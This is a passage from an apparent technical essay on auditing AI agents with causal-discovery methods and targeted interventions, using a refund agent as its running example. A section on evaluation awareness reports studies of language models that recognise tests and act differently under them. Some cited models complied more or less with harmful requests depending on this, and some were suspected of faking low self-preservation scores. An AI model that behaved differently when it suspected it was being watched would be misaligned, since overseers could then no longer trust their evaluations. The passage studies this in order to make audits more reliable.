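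Stability is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the count includes possible causes as well as definite ones. If an auditor resampled a large set of refund logs that lacked F, tone would be counted as a possible cause nearly every time, even though the agent ignores it.

Sani and colleagues also applied two popular explanation methods to the same classifiers. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that count for or against the prediction. SHAP assigns Shapley values to the pixels. Both mostly highlighted the bird or the lungs, and neither could show whether a highlighted wing mattered for its shape or its pattern. FCI could distinguish shape from pattern, but only because people had already labelled both. The comparison is therefore better evidence that labelled features are useful than that FCI is accurate.

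Nobody knows what either real classifier relied on, so these two studies cannot show that FCI found the right features. Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. They suggest checking the results by editing images, for example by adding a realistic effusion to an X-ray and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Selection bias

The X-ray data also have selection bias, in which the rule for including records creates or distorts the relations among variables. The researchers chose the images without pneumonia from those whose reports listed no findings, so any image with one of the seven findings is a pneumonia case. For instance, the data contain no patients who have effusion without pneumonia. A classifier that detected only some general sign of illness would therefore seem to respond to every finding.

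Selection can mislead an auditor even when the logs contain every variable the policy uses. Suppose the shop keeps records of all approvals and of all refusals to angry customers, who often appeal, but keeps only a quarter of its refusals to calm customers. The agent approves 10% of requests that report no fault, whatever their tone. In the surviving records, it appears to approve 10% of the angry ones and 31% of the calm ones, so it seems to penalise anger. Adjusting for F and V doesn't remove the difference. An auditor who knows the retention rule can count each recorded refusal to a calm customer four times, which brings the approval rate for calm requests back to 10%.

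The full version of FCI allows for selection, but its marks are then less informative. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) defines the marks for this case. An arrow from X to the action means that X affects the action or affects whether the record is kept in the logs. The meanings in the table above therefore hold only if nobody has filtered the logs on something that the action or its causes influence.

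### What interventions add and what they leave open

Editing an input can settle a question that can't be settled from logs alone. Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, but labelled a similar photograph with a light-skinned person "electronic device". When someone recoloured the dark hand, the label changed to "monocular". The edit is better evidence about skin colour than comparing different photographs, although the recolouring was crude and may have changed other things too.

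An experiment on one variable doesn't resolve the rest of the graph. Hou and colleagues prove that intervening separately on every recorded variable is enough to identify their type of graph uniquely, and in the worst case is necessary. One fewer intervention is enough if there are no hidden variables or selection. Their procedure needs at most 2.5 × d² tests for d variables, or 1,000 for 20. The resulting graph doesn't identify the hidden variables, though. For the refund agent, randomising the tone shows that the agent ignores it, but someone still has to read the messages to discover that faults explain the original gap.

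The timing of selection matters too. Hou and colleagues consider selection that happens after the intervention, such as when some cells in an experiment die before anyone can measure them. The earlier warning against discarding trials based on their results applies to this kind of selection.

*When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng et al., 2025) studies selection that happens before an intervention. In one example, blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the general population, but both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and a trial enrols only patients with the disease. A treatment that lowers glucose doesn't change the patients' hearing, but it does change the relation between their hearing and glucose. A standard discovery algorithm would conclude that hearing affects glucose. In another example, no graph of the usual kind fits the data. The paper's solution is a graph with separate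 copies of each affected variable before and after the intervention, in which selection depends on the earlier copy.

Auditors who start from cases that look interesting are selecting cases before they test a change, which can mislead them about its effect. Suppose an auditor collects requests that the refund agent refused, rewrites them all to sound angry and resubmits them. The agent approves 22% of them, but it would also approve 22% if the auditor resubmitted them unchanged, because its decisions are partly random and some of the original refusals happened by chance. An auditor who compares the new decisions only with the original refusals would wrongly credit the angry tone for the approvals. Setting the tone of each resubmitted request by coin flip, then comparing the angry requests with the calm ones, would avoid this mistake.

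### A language model's judgement that it is being tested

Language models sometimes treat a prompt as a test, which can change what they do. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, without implying that the model is conscious. An auditor's logs rarely record whether the model took a prompt for a test, and editing the prompt can change whether it does. A rewritten refund request may sound both angrier and more artificial. Randomising which requests to edit doesn't separate the two effects, because the edit changes both qualities at once. Suppose an agent approves requests 20 percentage points more often when it takes them for tests, and an edit raises the share it takes for tests from 10% to 50%. The approval rate would rise by 8 points even if the agent ignored tone.

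*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) shows that small details can make a model suspect a test. The researchers wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed in details such as whether a web address looked real or made up. Three open models suspected a test more often when the details looked made up. QwQ-32B carried out 16% of requests when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% when it did not. This difference does not show that suspicion made the model more cautious, because the requests that raised no suspicion may also have been less harmful, as the researchers think. Harmfulness would then be a common cause of suspicion and refusal.

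They therefore intervened on the models directly. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished reasoning about tests from other reasoning, then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken it, a technique known as steering. On their paired requests, steering raised the share of QwQ's responses that mentioned a test from 18% to 58%, or lowered it to under 1%.

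Steering towards awareness made models more likely to carry out harmful requests that looked hypothetical, the opposite of what the unedited comparison suggests. When requests included realistic details, the effect varied between models, and steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks. But on two of the three datasets, compliance didn't change significantly. An auditor therefore can't predict the size or even the direction of the bias.

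#### Measuring the judgement

If the auditor could record this judgement, it would no longer be a hidden variable, but the available measures of it disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

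Reading a model's activations has not solved the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But a prompt's score along that direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, which gave them a label for each response. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted the symbol from the model's activations.

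Some apparent detectors of evaluation awareness respond to the format of the prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The classifier labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format such as multiple choice. When Devbunova trained it on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error fell to 7.2%. But all the ordinary requests came from the same collection of conversations, so the improved classifier may have learned to recognise that collection.

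Dropping the responses that mention a test misses cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't say so. It can also introduce selection bias, because both the prompt and the model influence whether a response mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a check in a comparison of cues from users and from tools. The difference between the two remained, and for some models it grew.

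#### Separating it from the variable of interest

The simplest precaution is to use the same program to rewrite every message, including those that should stay calm. The angry and calm versions are then about equally artificial, though anger itself might still raise suspicion.

A stronger design varies the two factors independently, as Devbunova did with format and purpose. For the refund agent, the auditor would send both angry and calm messages under instructions that do and do not call the exchange a test. If the instruction makes the model treat both tones as tests, any remaining difference in its decisions between the tones must have another cause. The auditor has to check that the instruction has this effect. Telling Donnelly and colleagues' model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of the symbol from 5% to 94% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% on a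 set of agent tasks.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can use steering to suppress the model's judgement that it is being tested in every version of a prompt. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this check on two models that might have been faking low self-preservation scores because they recognised the test. Suppressing test awareness did not raise either model's score, which counts against that explanation.

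However, steering can also change traits other than the one it targets. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with features related to sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) also raised its test awareness. An auditor who steers a model to study one trait should therefore measure test awareness before and after, and one who steers test awareness should check that other traits have not changed.

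## Dependences that standard tests miss

Hidden common causes can make an agent seem to use a variable it ignores. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and rule out a variable the agent does use, because the dependence doesn't appear in the data. Discovery algorithms avoid this mistake only by assuming faithfulness. A learned policy can violate that assumption in several ways, which different experiments can detect.

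### Effects that cancel

Suppose a refund agent favours requests that report a fault but penalises angry ones. As before, 80% of requests that report a fault are angry, compared with 20% of the others. The table shows the agent's approval probabilities.

| Request | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No fault reported | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At either tone, a fault report raises the probability of approval by 0.3. But overall

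P(approve | fault) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

P(approve | no fault) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The PC algorithm finds that faults and decisions are independent and deletes the link between them in its first round. Its output then shows faults and decisions both causing the message's tone, which is impossible because the message comes before the decision. Given the time order, FCI would instead attribute the same pattern to a hidden common cause of tone and decision. This result would imply that the agent uses neither faults nor tone, although it uses both.

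Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, point out that with three variables, this kind of cancellation can't be detected from the independences alone, because the graph with converging arrows fits them equally well. An auditor can reveal the hidden dependence with an experiment that sets the tone of each request by coin flip. Anger then no longer accompanies faults, and the agent approves 65% of requests with a fault and 35% of those without. Shipping faulty products to random customers would not reveal it, because the extra anger would cancel the effect as it does in the logs.

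### Inputs that matter only in combination

Suppose an agent orders a fraud check whenever the customer's country differs from the card's. If there are only two countries, coded 0 and 1, the action is X₁ XOR X₂ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when the inputs differ. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent checks half of the requests whichever country the customer is from, and half whichever country the card is from. The action is then statistically independent of each input on its own, so PC deletes both links in its first round of tests.

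Marx and colleagues show that the pattern persists under noise. Suppose the agent does the opposite of its rule with probability p < 1/2. Each input on its own is still independent of the action, but the three variables are not jointly independent. All three equal 1 with probability p/4, which is less than the 1/8 expected if the action did not depend on the inputs.

Randomising the inputs can create this problem. If a share q of the cards comes from country 1, changing the customer's country from 0 to 1 changes the rate of checks from q to 1 − q. The difference is 1 − 2q, which is zero when the auditor assigns cards by a fair coin. If the coin picks country 1 for 70% of cards, the rate falls by 40 percentage points. The auditor can also hold the card fixed and change only the customer's country, which changes a noiseless agent's action every time.

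A chi-square test within each value of X₂ finds the dependence on X₁, but Fisher's z test misses it even when conditioning on X₂, because it assumes a single slope and the slopes for the two values of X₂ are opposite.

Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, under which a direct cause must be detectable either alone or in combination with one other variable. Algorithms built on it test pairs of inputs jointly, which means 190 pairs for 20 inputs. They would still miss a rule that depends on whether an odd number of three inputs equal 1, and Marx and colleagues note that nobody knows how common such rules are in real data.

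### Redundant inputs

Suppose an agent refuses a request if the fraud system has flagged it (X₁) or the account is on a blocklist (X₂), so the action is X₁ OR X₂. When a request has both warnings, removing either one alone doesn't change the decision. Leaving out one input at a time on these requests would therefore miss both dependences.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so its breaking does not depend on either throw by itself.

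Logs help little when both warnings are usually present. If each is missing from 1% of requests, independently of the other, then about 100 of 10,000 requests lack the flag, and only about one of those also lacks the blocklist entry. The agent therefore refuses about 99% of requests without the flag and 100% of those with it.

The auditor can expose the dependence by removing both warnings and then restoring one. Starting from a request with no warnings works equally well, since adding either one triggers a refusal. If an agent refuses only when both warnings are present, removing either one from a request with both changes the action, but adding one to a request with neither does not. Mueller therefore recommends switching causes off where they are present and on where they are absent.

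### Inputs that determine one another

In the normal maze, the floor and the pill determine each other, so we can't tell from the logs which one the agent follows. Sometimes one variable determines another, but not vice versa. Suppose a shop gives gold status to every customer who has spent more than €1,000, and its agent approves 90% of requests from gold customers and 50% of requests from other customers. The logs record both status and spending.

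Spending adds no information about the decision once the status is known, so PC correctly deletes spending. But spending determines the status, so the status also adds nothing once spending is known, and PC-stable deletes both. A scoring method would usually pick status, which predicts the decisions as well as spending does with fewer parameters.

That choice could still be wrong, because an agent that read the spending figure and applied its own €1,000 cut-off would produce identical logs. To find out which input the agent uses, the auditor has to show it a record whose status contradicts the spending, even if no real customer has such a record.

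### Agents that offset disturbances

A control system keeps some quantity at a target despite outside influences, as cruise control keeps a car's speed constant on hills. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that such systems inherently violate faithfulness, because their function is to remove the correlations that discovery algorithms look for.

In Kennaway's simplest example, the controller senses a quantity P and compares it with a target R. It adjusts its output O according to the gap, and P is the sum of the output and a disturbance D that the controller cannot sense:

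rate of change of O = k × (R − P)

P = O + D

Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100, let D vary randomly and slowly, and simulated 1,000 seconds.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and P | yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| D and O | none, only through P | −0.999 |

An auditor who relied on these correlations would conclude that the controller responds to the disturbance and not to P, the only quantity it senses.

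The near-zero correlation between O and P follows from a short argument. With R at 0, the first equation makes P equal to the rate of change of O, divided by −k. So the correlation between O and P is, apart from its sign, the correlation between a variable and its own rate of change. Over a period of length L, the average of O times its rate of change is

(final O² − initial O²) / 2L.

If O stays within bounds, both this and the average rate of change shrink to zero as L grows, so the correlation vanishes. The result holds for any positive k and any disturbance that keeps O bounded. Kennaway calls the violation robust because neither changing the parameters nor collecting more data restores the correlation.

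That claim holds exactly for O and P but not for D and P. Since D = P − O, and O and P are uncorrelated, the covariance of D and P equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In the simulation, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, so the correlation was 1/23.2, or about 0.043. Enough data would reveal this correlation, but it gets smaller as the control gets better.

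The action O and the observation P are related even though their correlation is zero. The change in O from one moment to the next is proportional to P, so an auditor who logs every step can find the dependence by comparing each change in the action with the observation just before it. Kennaway warns that sampling too slowly destroys this information.

Kennaway describes an experiment for detecting control, called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to move P, the variable suspected of being controlled. If P barely moves and something else changes in the opposite direction, that other variable is probably the output of a control system. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the system to counteract. Setting P directly is less reliable, because the experimenter either overpowers the controller, and so studies it in an abnormal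 state, or just adds another disturbance.

An experiment can mislead someone who doesn't suspect that a variable is being controlled. A candle near a thermostat makes the furnace slow down, which leaves the rest of the room colder, and an observer might then search for a device that detects candles. When the agent runs in a simulator, the auditor can instead falsify the agent's reading of P. If that reading stayed above the target, the output of Kennaway's controller would fall steadily.

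### Why near-cancellation is enough

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows vary at random. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) calls this perhaps the most powerful and most frequently used argument for the assumption.

Kennaway's example doesn't contradict the theorem behind this defence, because the theorem covers only systems without feedback. But the example shows that the defence assumes causal strengths are drawn at random. Engineers build controllers to cancel disturbances, and training can produce agents that do the same. An auditor who randomises with fair coins likewise chooses the one probability at which standard tests miss an XOR dependence.

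Even where exact cancellation is implausible, tests on a limited number of records can miss a dependence whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose that, in the first example, anger lowers the agent's approval probability by 0.49 instead of 0.50. The approval rates with and without a fault report then differ by 0.6 percentage points. To detect this difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 109,000 requests of each kind, even though a fault report changes the approval probability by 30 percentage points when tone is held fixed.

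Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, worked out how often this happens in linear systems with Gaussian noise. They used a stricter condition, strong faithfulness, which requires every correlation that the graph does not force to zero, including correlations after adjusting for other variables, to be larger in magnitude than some λ. If λ is 0.01, for example, a test needs about 78,000 records to detect a correlation just above λ.

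Standard tests can miss a dependence when effects along different paths nearly cancel. Suppose X₁ affects X₂ with strength a, X₂ affects X₃ with strength b, and X₁ also affects X₃ directly with strength c. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is then c + ab, which is exactly zero only on a surface in the space of possible strengths, but close to zero in a layer around that surface. Each additional pair of variables and each conditioning set can add another surface and layer, and with enough of them the layers fill most of the space.

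The researchers generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with arrow strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the systems violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. Excluding weak arrows helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where many paths can cancel. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) notes that later work on neural causal discovery confirmed these findings for non-linear models.

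These shares overstate the danger for any one search, since PC runs only some of the possible tests. They also assume that the order of the variables is unknown. Uhler and colleagues explain that when the order is known, each possible arrow can be checked with one test that adjusts for the other earlier variables, without assuming faithfulness. An auditor who has recorded every input can therefore avoid cancellation by testing whether the action depends on each input given all the others. Small effects remain hard to detect, and this approach can't help when the logs lack the necessary combinations of inputs, for example because redundant warnings are always present or inputs determine one another.

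### Compensation inside neural networks

An auditor with access to a network's internals can disable (ablate) a component and see whether the output changes. Redundancy makes this test unreliable. Mueller describes two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. Disabling either one has little effect because the other is enough to keep the third neuron's activation high, so a search that tests one neuron at a time may discard both.

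Mueller distinguishes simultaneous redundancy from preemption, in which a second cause takes effect only when the first is missing. As of 2024, researchers had observed preemption in large language models but not simultaneous redundancy. Mueller adds that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can still be found separately.

Preemption in language models is called self-repair. The usual test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers measure the difference between the model's scores, called logits, for the two names. Attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, do much of the computation.

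In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the language model GPT-2 small, where three attention heads normally write the correct name to the output. Disabling all three reduced the correct name's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

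To find backups without knowing them in advance, the researchers disabled each of the other 141 heads, first with the three main heads working and then without them. They ranked the heads by how much their effect grew without the main heads. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. The researchers also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until someone removes the main one.

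Two controls support the result. When other trios of heads were disabled, with similar damage, the same ranking did no better than chance at finding these backups, so general disruption does not explain the result. Disabling the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

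#### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributed part of the effect to layer normalisation, which rescales the network's signals, and part to neurons that normally oppose earlier components. If a component adds x to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, disabling the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x even though no backup has switched on.

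In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of constant opposition explains self-repair in general. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, removed it and then reversed it. If a component switches on, its response should stay flat and then jump, whereas constant opposition should change in proportion to the signal.

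Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those contributed more as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, including five known backup heads.

There is good evidence that the response is gradual, but not that it is strictly proportional. Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve predicted the held-out intermediate steps about six times better than a straight line, by their measure of error. The measurements are also averages over many prompts, so they could look gradual even if components switched on abruptly at different points for different prompts.

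In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found both effects in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. When they disabled ten heads, the rest of the network made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the 0.51 is a net change that could include other components that also suppressed the name less.

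Normalisation seems to play a minor part in all three 2026 studies. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at 4.5% at most, though they caution that this figure comes from reversing signals and may not apply to deleting components. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, their method found the backups even more reliably.

The amount of repair also varies between models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. If disabling a component in a small model has little effect, an auditor can't assume that its counterpart in a large model is unimportant.

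Whichever explanation is right, a small change after removing one component doesn't show that the component was unimportant. Auditors also have to test its possible substitutes while it is disabled. These studies removed internal components rather than observable inputs, so they don't show how often agents treat two inputs as interchangeable.

### Remedies and their cost

Changing one input while holding the others fixed reveals cancellation and XOR. Detecting redundancy requires either changing several inputs together or starting from more than one setting of the inputs. The table compares designs for an agent with 20 yes-or-no inputs that the auditor can set freely.

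| Design | Settings to run | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change each input from one baseline | 21 | OR, if both inputs are present in the baseline |
| Change each input from two baselines, all present and all absent | 42 | A rule that needs any two of three warnings |
| Remove every single input and every pair from the all-present baseline | 211 | OR with three inputs |
| Change each input from 23 random baselines | 483 | Dependences that appear in few settings |
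| Run every combination | 1,048,576 | Nothing |

Testing one warning at a time from either extreme baseline misses the two-of-three rule, because removing one of three warnings leaves two and adding one to none leaves one, so the action doesn't change. A single random baseline reveals the effect of any given warning half the time, and of at least one warning 75% of the time. With 23 random baselines, the auditor has at least a 95% chance of catching any given input that changes the action in at least an eighth of settings.

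If the agent acts partly at random, the auditor has to test each setting repeatedly. Distinguishing a 40% approval rate from a 60% one takes about 100 trials per setting, or about 275 after a Bonferroni correction for the 460 comparisons in the random-baseline design. The corrected total is about 130,000 trials. The next section covers ways to search joint interventions with fewer trials.

Removing a known cause before testing the others takes far fewer evaluations than testing every pair of possible causes. Gong and colleagues needed 284 evaluations to rank 141 heads, whereas disabling every pair of the model's 144 heads would have taken more than 10,000. But the auditor must already know which cause to remove. Mueller points out that the method works for preemption, where the main cause shows up first, but with simultaneous redundancy there may be no obvious cause to remove first.

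Any practical design will miss some dependences. If the agent responds to a variable only when ten other inputs take particular values, the auditor needs about 3,100 random baselines for a 95% chance of including one such setting. No number of trials can separate the effects of inputs that the auditor can't set independently. For inputs that can be set independently, an auditor who finds no effect can still put an upper limit on how often one occurs. If changing an input never alters a deterministic agent's action in 300 random baselines, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the input matters in fewer than 1% of settings drawn the same way.

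## Choosing which intervention to run next

The designs in the previous section fix every trial in advance. An auditor can often run fewer trials by using the results so far to choose the next one. Déletang and colleagues show this reasoning in its simplest form, with two candidate graphs and one possible experiment.

### The mimic experiment

A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One of them leads, choosing its direction at random. The other copies the leader 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. They usually move together and neither moves first, so an analyst can't tell which one leads by watching, and the probability that blue leads stays at 0.50 however long the analyst watches.

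The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue leads, it ignores red and still goes left only half the time. If red leads, blue usually follows it. Bayes' rule gives the update:

new probability of a graph ∝ old probability × probability of the result under that graph

Red's forced move adds no factor of its own, for the same reason that a forced variable drops out of the interventional likelihood. If blue steps right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.82. If blue steps left, it falls to 0.36. The fall is smaller than the rise because blue would often have gone left even as the leader. (These figures fit an imitator that matches the leader about 89% of the time. The paper's description implies 95%, which would make both changes slightly larger.)

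Repeating the trial strengthens the conclusion. If blue follows red in five forced trials in a row, the probability that blue leads drops to about 5%.

### Expected information gain

With several experiments to choose from, the auditor can estimate how much each would reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the candidate graphs and p is each graph's probability. Two equally likely graphs have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is

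H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

where the sum runs over the possible results. In the mimic experiment, blue steps left with probability 0.69, which leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty, and right with probability 0.31, which leaves 0.67. The expected gain is 0.14 bits. Watching without intervening gains nothing.

Suppose the refund agent's auditor has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely hypotheses. Either the agent approves 90% of requests that report a fault and 10% of the others, or it approves 90% of angry requests and 10% of calm ones. Testing an angry request that reports a fault would provide no information, because both hypotheses predict approval with probability 0.9. Testing a calm request that reports a fault would provide 0.53 bits, because one hypothesis predicts approval with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In general, the best trial is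 one for which the predictions of the likely hypotheses differ most.

The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the auditor's list. If the agent follows a rule that isn't on the list, the auditor can still become confident in a wrong one. Planning one trial at a time can also miss useful experiments. When the auditor has no idea what rule a deterministic agent follows, one decision gives no information about which inputs matter, so every possible first trial has a gain of zero. Two requests that differ in one input can be informative, so the auditor should score such pairs as a single experiment.

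### Searching 64 inputs

With 64 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2⁶⁴ possible sets of parents. That is far too many to list and update, so the auditor needs a search method that doesn't enumerate them all.

With 64 binary inputs, the simplest approach is to change one input at a time from a baseline, which takes 65 settings. Another option is to set all the inputs by coin flip in every trial, then compare the trials where each input was 1 with those where it was 0. Every trial provides evidence about every input. If a deterministic agent copies one input, then after 12 random trials there is only about a 3% chance that any of the other 63 has matched the action in every trial or differed from it in every trial.

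Binary search starts from two settings on which a deterministic policy acts differently. Suppose the agent approves request x and refuses request y, and the two differ in all 64 inputs. The auditor builds a hybrid that takes its first 32 inputs from y and the rest from x. The hybrid differs from each request in only 32 inputs, and the agent's decision on it must differ from its decision on one of them. The auditor keeps the hybrid and the request that got the opposite decision, then halves the difference again. After six queries, the two remaining requests differ in one input and get different decisions, which meets the definition of direct dependence on that input. Programmers use much the same method to find the change that broke a program.

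Because binary search never averages over the other inputs, it also finds the XOR dependences that randomising with fair coins misses. The auditor can often find the starting pair, one approved setting and one refused, in the logs. Without logs, the auditor can try random settings, which takes a few tries if the agent approves half of them but about 100 if it refuses only 1%.

To find the next relevant input, the auditor gives both requests the same values for the inputs already found, redraws the rest until the decisions differ, and searches again. The auditor should repeat this with other values of the known inputs, since one of two redundant warnings affects the decision only when the other is absent. For an agent that uses five of the 64 inputs, the searches take about 30 queries, plus those needed to find each starting pair.

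A hybrid made from halves of two refund requests may describe a purchase that makes no sense. As with other unfamiliar inputs, the auditor should check whether any dependence found with hybrids also appears in ordinary requests.

#### What randomness adds

If the agent acts partly at random, a single decision isn't enough to show which side of the search a hybrid belongs on. When every hybrid has an approval rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, a majority of seven trials gives the wrong side about 0.3% of the time, so six steps take 42 trials and have a 98% chance of all being correct. If the two rates are closer together, each step takes many more trials. The figures in the last column of the table are for a case where one input matters, the agent approves 60% of requests when that input is 1 and 40% when it is 0, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of finding it. The first two figures in that column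 include a Bonferroni correction for 64 comparisons.

| Strategy | If the rule is XOR | Trials, deterministic agent | Trials, rates of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one input at a time | finds both inputs | 65 | about 14,000 |
| Randomise all inputs together | shows no average effects | 12 | about 440 |
| Binary search from a known pair | finds one input per search | 6 | about 460 |

With this much noise, binary search loses its advantage. Randomising takes about as many runs, tests all 64 inputs and doesn't need a starting pair, which would take many runs to find and confirm at these rates. One option is to randomise first to catch average effects, then use binary search on pairs of requests whose decisions the inputs found so far can't explain.

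The search is also harder when a hybrid's approval rate falls between the two original rates. The original refund agent approves 90% of requests that report a fault on a cheap order and 10% of requests that report no fault on an expensive order. If it approves 50% of hybrid requests that report a fault on an expensive order, both halves of the search contain a relevant input, and each gap is 40 percentage points instead of 80. The auditor can follow the larger gap, or either one if they are equal, but the gaps may keep shrinking if many inputs each have a small effect.

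### Recovering a whole graph

Much of the theory of choosing experiments concerns a different task, finding every arrow among a set of variables. In 2005 Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that if each experiment can randomise any number of the N variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough and in the worst case necessary. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the number is N − 1. With 64 variables, the number therefore rises from 7 to 63 when experiments are limited to one variable each. These bounds assume no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback.

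The seven experiments come from numbering the variables from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on through the sixth. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one but not the other, which tests for an arrow from the randomised variable to the other. The seventh experiment randomises nothing and shows which pairs are linked at all.

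Elrefaey and Pan (2025), in *From Observation to Orientation*, distinguish fixed designs like this one from adaptive designs, which choose each experiment after analysing the last. Their adaptive method repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose which variables to randomise, aiming to settle the directions of as many unresolved links as possible within a budget. It then infers any other directions that follow logically. In simulations, it recovered the full graph with fewer experiments than choosing variables at random.

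An auditor who wants only the action's parents needs just one experiment in Eberhardt's sense, because randomising all the inputs together removes every relation among them and leaves only their effects on the action. This doesn't work for recovering the whole graph, since an experiment can't show what normally causes a variable that the experimenter sets. But the bounds are on the number of experiments, and they assume that each has enough trials for error-free tests. Most of the work in an audit is running those trials and covering the necessary combinations of inputs, so the bounds are little help in estimating how much work an audit will take.

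Methods for learning whole graphs can also mislead an auditor when they randomise one variable and let the others respond, because this measures the variable's total effect on the decision rather than its direct effect.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is an influential early example of using targeted interventions on learned policies. In imitation learning, a network learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It then drives badly on the road, where the light comes on only after the network brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard learns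 to brake for pedestrians instead.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, the added input made the network better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving study in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

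#### A policy for every set of inputs

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. For each training example, a random mask G of zeros and ones decides which inputs the network sees:

policy for mask G = f(X × G, G)

Multiplying the inputs X by the mask sets the hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives the mask, which distinguishes hidden inputs from those whose true value is zero. With n inputs, one round of training produces 2ⁿ policies.

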